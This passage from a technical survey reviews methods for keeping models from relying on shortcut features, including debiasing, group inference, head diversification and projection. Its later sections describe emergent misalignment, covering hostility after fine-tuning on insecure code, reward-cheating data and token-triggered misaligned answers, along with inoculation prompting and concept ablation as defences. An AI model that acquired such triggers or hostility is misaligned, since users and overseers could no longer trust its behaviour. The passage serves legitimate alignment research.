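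Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a briefly trained copy of BERT instead of a smaller network. For MNLI, they trained it on 2,000 examples for three passes. They proposed choosing these numbers without target data, so that the copy is right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it has not seen and more than 90% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.9.

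This rule came from an experiment with a planted shortcut. Utama and colleagues added a number to the start of 30% of the MNLI hypotheses and made it match the label in most of those. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples where the number matched the label and on almost none where it didn't. But such a number is about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler ones.

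The rule also selects a badly overconfident model, and overconfidence can make product of experts reverse a shortcut. To limit this, Utama and colleagues weaken the correction during training by raising the bias-only probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8. With two labels, a power of 0.8 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.85. On HANS, product of experts scored 68.5% without this step and 66.8% with it, compared with 67.9% when the bias-only model was built by hand and 61.5% for standard training. On MNLI, it scored 80.7% without the step and 81.9% with it. The loss was larger on Quora question pairs, where the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4 without the step and to 80.7 with it.

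Ten copies trained on different samples of MNLI behaved similarly, apart from one that failed to learn anything. The other nine were right on 79% to 85% of the examples that word overlap solves and on 56% to 59% of the rest. The second range is high for a model meant to learn only shortcuts, so the copies had learned either other shortcuts or part of the real task. The main model is trained not to rely on either.

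The best evidence for this approach comes from four other inference datasets, for which Utama and colleagues did no tuning. With confidence regularisation, the briefly trained copy raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. A bias-only model for word overlap raised it on two and lowered it on the other two. The briefly trained copy's gains were small, but they did not require knowing how any of the four datasets differed from MNLI.

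*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) removes the separate weak model. It derives the bias-only model from the main model's shallow representations, trains the two together, and reports competitive results on three language tasks.

### When the core feature is easier to learn

All these methods correct for whatever a network learns first. If that is the core feature, they make the model worse.

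Suppose colour is easy to learn and shape is hard, but colour is now the core feature. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time everywhere, while shape does so 75% of the time in training and 25% in the target. The training data are the same as in the original example. Standard training learns the colour rule and scores 90% on this target. Just Train Twice with λ = 9 makes colour uninformative, so the final network learns the shape rule and scores 25%. On the original target with c = 0.1, the same procedure on the same data raises accuracy from 10% to 75%.

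*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real dataset where it matters whether the simplest feature is the shortcut. Methods that assume it is work on Coloured MNIST when the task is to recognise digits, but fail when the task is to name the colour. In medicine, the redness of a rash may be clinically important and easier to learn than a faint, misleading pattern from one clinic's camera.

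The first model's errors also depend on how it was trained. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first model was trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and worse outside that range. Jo and colleagues point out that different training procedures select different examples, so two developers with the same data may correct for different things.

### Shortcuts that few examples carry

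Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that existing methods work on benchmarks because nearly every training example there carries the shortcut. They measure the magnitude of a feature value a by

KL(P(y), P(y | a)),

the divergence between the label frequencies in the whole dataset and those among examples with that value. The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose feature value has a magnitude above some threshold. In the colour-and-shape example, both colours have a magnitude of 0.51, so with a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 1.

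The benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues examined also have a prevalence of 1. At the same threshold, prevalence is 0.08 in COCO, a collection of web photographs in which skateboarders are mostly men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of reoffending risk scores correlated with race. They found that existing methods failed on data with such low prevalence.

A variant of the colour-and-shape example shows how this can happen. Suppose only 800 of 10,000 images carry a coloured mark, which indicates the correct label 90% of the time. Shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time, in both marked and unmarked images. The first network follows the mark where there is one and shape elsewhere, so it misclassifies 80 marked images and 2,300 unmarked ones, which means that only 3% of its errors are images where the mark indicates the wrong label.

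No value of λ makes the final network ignore the mark and still use shape correctly. It relies on shape over the mark only if λ exceeds 3. But then the 2,300 misclassified unmarked images outweigh the 6,900 that the first network classified correctly, and the final network learns to predict the opposite of what shape indicates on unmarked images.

Two datasets can't establish what is typical, and how common a shortcut is depends on how one defines it. Fewer than 1% of MNLI examples have a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, yet weak models helped on HANS. Partial overlap is much more common, and a weak model can learn from that too.

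### Blurred images, generated images and clusters

Several recent methods look for the rare examples without relying on early errors. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) proposed a test for networks that have already fitted all their training data. Such a network has memorised the examples that contradict the shortcut, and Kumar expects memorised predictions to be more fragile. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. It then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network, drawing equally from the four resulting sets.

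On Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two rare groups, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups. Much of the remaining gap arises because the flagged sets also contain many images from the common groups. As a result, only about 26% of the waterbirds drawn in retraining were on land, compared with 5% in the original data and 50% when the true groups are balanced.

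Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and one level of blur, chosen to remove fine detail while preserving colour and coarse structure. This blur suits Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, which is larger than the bird. If the shortcut were a thin ruler beside a skin lesion, blurring might remove the ruler and flag the common images instead. The method needs no group labels, but whether a given blur works depends on what the shortcut looks like.

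In September 2026, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, replaced the group-labelled validation set with generated images. Their method has these steps:

1. Represent the training images with CLIP and cluster them within each class.
2. Fine-tune an image generator to produce images from a class name and a cluster.
3. Generate as many new training images as there are real ones, mostly from rare clusters, and train a network on both.
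4. Generate a second set with equally many images from each cluster, after merging near-duplicates, and refit the network's last layer to it.

Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, a dataset of photos of cats and dogs with different objects. Standard training gave 73.2%, 44.6% and 64.2%. Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA seems to come from refitting the last layer, since the extra training images alone gave only 77.5% and 49.8%.

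The result depends on the size of the second generated set. In a separate test without the extra training images, 8, 12 and 16 images per cluster gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% on Waterbirds. Using 2, 4 and 6 images gave 62.6%, 68.5% and 73.4% on MetaShift, where the smallest set did slightly worse than standard training. A developer without group labels would have trouble choosing between these sizes. The method also assumes that CLIP groups images by the shortcut, which is plausible for backgrounds and gender. Luo and colleagues tested it only on benchmarks with known, visible shortcuts like these.

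Li and colleagues cluster examples in the trained network's representation by computing the centre of each class and separating the examples that lie closer to another class's centre. If the shortcut dominates the representation, the separated examples should be the ones that contradict it. They average the two sets with equal weight to estimate where the class centre would be without the shortcut. They then rescale the representation to move examples towards that point and refit the last layer.

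Their proof shows how strong the shortcut has to be for the method to work. Suppose each example has two coordinates, a shortcut of ±B whose sign matches the label 90% of the time and a core feature of ±1 whose sign always matches it. The class centres are then (0.8B, 1) and (−0.8B, −1). An example of the first class that contradicts the shortcut lies at (−B, 1), which is closer to the wrong centre only if 0.8B² > 1, or B > 1.12. If the shortcut is weaker, the method does not find these examples, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

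They report a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, but they learned the rescaling from validation data. According to Luo and colleagues' counts, half of the validation images in each Waterbirds class contradict the shortcut, compared with 5% of the training images. The class centres in the validation set are therefore already close to what the method is meant to estimate. The comparison with Just Train Twice is also misleading, because it lists that method as needing no group labels but uses the 86.7% the method reached when tuned with group labels.

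One of their tests used CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, without naming a shortcut in advance. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Group DRO reached 74.5% worst-group accuracy. Heat maps suggest that the standard model had relied on medical devices in the images. This is better evidence than another result on Waterbirds would be, but somebody still had to define groups to measure the improvement.

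### Predictors that disagree on the target

If the training data fit several rules equally well, a developer can learn more than one and postpone the choice. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with DivDis, a network that has a shared representation and several last layers, called heads. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled target inputs. Training minimises

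Σᵢ loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ), p(y)).

The loss is the ordinary training loss. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on target inputs, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term stops a head from giving every target input the same label.

Lee and colleagues train the heads to be independent because a head that always contradicted another would rely on the same feature. This works best when the features are uncorrelated in the target data. At c = 0.5, a colour head and a shape head are independent. At c = 0.1, the correlation is reversed, so the heads conflict on 70% of inputs, and their mutual information is as high as in training, where they agree on 70%.

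D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models one after another. In the two-class version, the first model learns in the standard way. The second minimises its training loss plus a term that penalises agreement with the first on out-of-distribution inputs.

Neither method can use the training labels to choose which predictor to keep. The two targets where colour and shape swap roles also have identical inputs, so each method produces the same pair of predictors for both targets. DivDis therefore uses labels for the target inputs where its heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keeps the head that predicts the most labels correctly. At c = 0.1, even one label usually identifies the better rule, because shape is right 96% of the time when it conflicts with colour.

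Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds whose training images all follow the shortcut. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached only 36.0% with the same selection step, since both had learned to rely on the background. In these fully correlated tests, DivDis with 4 target labels beat standard training and last-layer retraining with 128 labels. But those methods did not have the unlabelled target images, so part of the advantage comes from additional target data.

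On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. It also depends less on group labels for tuning than Just Train Twice does. When tuned by average target accuracy, it scored 81.0% on the original Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA. Tuning with group labels did not improve the CelebA result.

A person can also choose a head without target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses. Lee and colleagues tried this on images that pair a digit with a photograph. Heat maps for a single training image were enough to show that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph, but they could pick the right head only because they already knew the photograph was the core feature.

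## Removing features that a person has judged irrelevant

A person who uses heat maps to choose between two DivDis heads relies on knowledge of the task instead of target labels. A person can also use this knowledge to repair a single trained model by finding out which features the model uses, deciding which of them it should ignore, and editing or retraining the model to suppress them.

### Finding what an image classifier uses

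An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to compute one, passes the model's output score back layer by layer. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the shares add up to the output score. In the two-number representation of colour and shape, suppose colour indicates A and shape indicates B. The score for A is 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, of which colour receives 2.2 and shape −1.1. The map shows that colour outweighed shape in the model's prediction.

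Each map explains only one decision, and a shortcut may appear in only some of the images, so spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) analyzes the maps of a whole dataset together. It measures how similar the maps are, places similar ones close together in a low-dimensional space, and looks for clusters there. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one way of reaching a decision, such as relying on a watermark or on the shape of a mouth. A person then judges which of these ways are legitimate. The clusters can also serve as group labels for methods that need them.

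### Projection and sensitivity penalties

Once someone has named the shortcut feature and labelled some examples for it, a developer can look for its direction in the model's activations. A simple estimate is the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the feature, scaled to length 1. Both sets should come from the same class. In the colour-and-shape example, the averages for the two colours then differ by 2 in the colour coordinate and by 0 in the shape coordinate, so the estimated direction contains only colour. If the developer pools the classes, the averages also differ by 0.8 in the shape coordinate, because colour and shape tend to agree in training. Removing the resulting direction would also remove some information about shape.

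Let v be the direction, a the activations for one input, and z the average activations of examples without the shortcut feature. Projection replaces a with

a′ = (I − v vᵀ) a + v vᵀ z.

The first term removes the component of a along v, and the second inserts the component of z along v, so every input has the same value along v.

Suppose z comes from examples whose colour indicates B. Projection then sets every colour coordinate to −1, which adds −2.2 to every score for A. Shape can add only 1.1, so the model predicts B for every input and is 50% accurate. Retraining the last layer raises accuracy to 75% for every value of c. The layers before the projection have to stay frozen, or the network could encode colour in a new direction.

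A sensitivity penalty changes the training loss instead:

L = L_CE + λ (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)².

Here L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, f(a) contains the class scores that the rest of the network computes from a, and m contains a weight for each class. The penalty is large if a small step along v would change the scores. In the example, it is λ times the square of the colour weight. Setting a class's weight in m to zero switches the penalty off for that class. This is useful if a feature is a shortcut for one class but real evidence for another, a distinction that projection can't make.

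Neither method encourages the model to learn the reversed colour rule, as product of experts can. But both depend on an accurate direction and assume that a single direction captures the feature. The SFID results showed that a feature can still be read from other parts of a representation after an edit.

### Training on counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds the images that the training set lacks. It works as follows:

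1. An image generator changes a training image slightly, until the model predicts the other class.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, decides whether the image really belongs to the other class now.
3. If it doesn't, the model must have responded to an irrelevant change. The image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the enlarged set.

For example, the generator might turn a red A green. If the model now predicts B, the teacher says the shape is still an A, and the method adds the green A to the training set. The method needs no group labels, and earlier work found that it can help even when the shortcut matches the label in every training example. However, generating the images takes a lot of computation.

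### Delzer and Bender's comparison

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared these three methods with last-layer retraining and group DRO on five datasets:

- Squares contains artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- CelebA Smiling adds a watermark to photographs of faces, and its opacity is the shortcut.
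- CelebA Blond uses gender as a shortcut for hair colour.
- Camelyon17 here includes tissue from only two hospitals, whose tints are the shortcut.
- Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. Size correlates with maturity, but the correct criterion is the number of cell layers.

Every dataset except Follicles has two variants of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric variant, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images, and each of the two minority groups has 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric variant, the shortcut is absent from 98% of one class and present in half of the other, so there is only one minority group, also with 8 training images and 2 validation images.

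For each dataset, every method was applied to the same network, which had been trained in the standard way. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies on test data, in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from true group labels and the second from labels inferred with SpRAy. If a method that needs group labels has only one figure, SpRAy failed to produce usable labels.

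| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
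| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |
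| Mean with true labels | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Counterfactual distillation ranked first on six of the nine datasets, but its averages sometimes hide poor performance on one group. On symmetric Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for the sensitivity penalty. On the asymmetric variant, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Delzer and Bender's comparison also favoured the method, which Bender helped to develop. In place of a human expert, they used a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so this teacher had learned from many examples that contradict the shortcut. They chose when to stop the method's training by how often the teacher agreed with the model, whereas the other methods relied on validation sets with two images per minority group. Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images to learn from, and the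 network had already fitted nearly all of them in its original training. On Follicles, where last-layer retraining had 93 images per group, it gained 10.2 points.

Label inference failed on four of the nine datasets: asymmetric Smiling, both versions of Blond and symmetric Camelyon17. On Blond, the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, they followed a black bar covering part of a few images, all of healthy tissue. The background colour and the black bar may well be shortcuts too, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to test a correction for them.

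Even when the inferred labels were usable, they could be inaccurate. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that actually had 10, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender mostly drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their labels.

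Poor labels do the most harm when a method has many settings to tune. With inferred labels on symmetric Smiling, the sensitivity penalty scored 57.0%. Another of its 20 best candidates on the validation set would have scored about as well as the model chosen with true labels. The correction had therefore worked, but the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice. Such mistakes sometimes happened with true labels too. On Follicles, estimating the direction differently would have raised projection from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the worse estimate scored higher on the validation set.

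### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may express hostility towards humans when answering unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Here the insecure code is the training distribution and the unrelated questions are the target distribution.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies projection to this problem. The developer first looks for directions in the model's activations, for instance with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. A person reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the method removes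 these directions from the activations:

a′ = a − V Vᵀ a,

where the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions. After training, the model runs without the projection.

In the colour-and-shape example, if the colour coordinate is zero throughout fine-tuning, the gradient on the colour weight is also zero, so the weight keeps its old value. A model that did not rely on colour before fine-tuning will not learn to rely on it. But if the model already relied on colour, it will do so again as soon as the projection ends.

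Casademunt and colleagues tested concept ablation on three tasks. For emergent misalignment, they reported that it made misaligned answers about ten times less frequent without worsening performance on the training distribution. Riché, Tan and colleagues later compared it with other methods in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), fine-tuning models on nine datasets that each combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one than several other methods, though the confidence intervals are wide and results varied a lot between datasets. Riché and colleagues developed some of the competing methods.

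### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs only a written description of the unwanted trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tune the model as usual on examples with an added instruction that asks for the trait, then leave the instruction out at test time. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

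In one test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. But it learned to use capitals less well than it did without the instruction, so suppressing one trait partly suppressed the other. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, did not show this effect.

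For emergent misalignment, a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three datasets tested: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task's scoring, and unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow task.

The instruction has to describe what will go wrong. On the insecure-code data, instructions that mentioned malice or subtle errors in code worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned neither failed. Tan and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 6,000 examples of secure code and 6,000 of insecure code, with a special token marking the insecure ones. These models gave misaligned answers whenever the token appeared. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this without naming the token, but one that mentioned only malice was much less effective. The developer therefore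 has to suspect that there is a trigger, even without knowing exactly what it is.

The model must also be able to show the trait when asked. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training lead to less of it afterwards. Riché and colleagues tested a case where no instruction could elicit the trait. They trained a model on French text in a cipher it did not know, aiming for it to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher.

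The paper's own method replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter is first trained to produce the unwanted trait, then kept attached but frozen while the model learns the task, and finally discarded. This worked on the cipher, but it requires training data that show the unwanted trait.

Inoculation prompting can also leave the trait in place for other prompts to trigger. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model at test time that it writes insecure code could still produce misaligned answers to other questions. In experiments by Riché and colleagues, even prompts that negated the original instruction could bring the trait back. The basic version of their adapter left fewer and much weaker triggers.

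### Editing the shortcut at test time

A user who cannot retrain a model can change the shortcut in the input instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, write a version of each text for every possible value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) M(τ(x, s)).

Here τ(x, s) is the text x edited so that the shortcut has value s, M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights w_s(x) add up to 1.

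In the colour-and-shape example, when an input's shape indicates A, a model that has learned the training probabilities gives A a probability of 0.964 if the colour also indicates A and 0.25 if it indicates B. The equally weighted average is 0.61, so the prediction follows shape whatever the input's colour. But the correct probability is 0.75, which requires weights that match how often each colour accompanies this shape in training, 70% and 30%: 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

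Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, predictions made with any fixed weights rank the inputs as well as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, though the predicted probabilities may be wrong. Better weights depend on the training distribution, which users usually don't know, so Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. Select-CTTA uses a batch of unlabelled target texts to check whether the estimates look reliable. If they don't, it weights all versions equally.

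The experiments used six language models and two tasks. In the first task, the model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence giving the user's opinion. In the second, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is gender. In the training data, one value of the shortcut occurred in 95% of examples with one label and 5% of examples with the other. The test data reversed these frequencies. The table gives the average AUC. Some models learned to predict both the text and the label, while others learned to predict only the label.

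| Fine-tuning | Task | No correction | Equal weights | Select-CTTA | Model fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and label | Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Text and label | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Label only | Mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Label only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| None | Mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.609 | not applicable |
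| None | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.792 | not applicable |

Equal weights account for nearly all of the improvement, so most of it requires no target data. But both shortcuts are unusually easy to edit. A simple rule can replace the opinion sentence, and another language model can change the names and pronouns in a biography. A shortcut spread across a text's style would be harder to edit, and nobody could be sure that the edit had changed nothing else.

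### Knowledge without target data

These methods can work without examples from the target, except for Select-CTTA, which uses a batch of unlabelled target texts. They still need knowledge of the target, because someone has to predict which features will fail there. In the version of the example where colour is the core feature, a person who wrongly removes it lowers target accuracy from 90% to 25%, the same loss that Just Train Twice causes.

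Knowing that a feature is irrelevant is easier than getting a labelled sample from the target. A pathologist can rule out tint as a sign of cancer without seeing the next hospital's slides or knowing how tint relates to the diagnosis there. In the colour-and-shape example, projection gives 75% accuracy whether c is 0.9 or 0.1, so the person only has to judge that the model should not depend on the correlation and doesn't have to predict how it will change.

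But removing one shortcut can leave the model relying on another. Suppose texture also predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in training and 10% in the target, independently of colour and shape given the label. If the developer removes only colour, the model will rely on texture, which is still more reliable than shape in the training data, and accuracy on the target will stay at 10%. Neither ordinary validation data nor a test that changes only colour would reveal the problem.

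Even if nobody names the shortcut, a method can receive the same information through its validation data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, give less weight to training examples whose gradients point away from those of a validation set. In their experiments, 70% of the training examples follow a shortcut rule, while all 500 validation examples follow the true rule. Building such a validation set requires knowing the true rule or having data on which the shortcut fails.

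Counterfactual distillation comes closest to an exception, because the teacher doesn't have to predict the shortcut. The generated images show which changes affect the model, and the teacher only has to classify these unusual images correctly. But the generator has to be able to change the feature, and its developers designed it to make changes that people can notice. The teacher also needs enough expertise to judge the images. When the method failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images and could not tell what was wrong with them.
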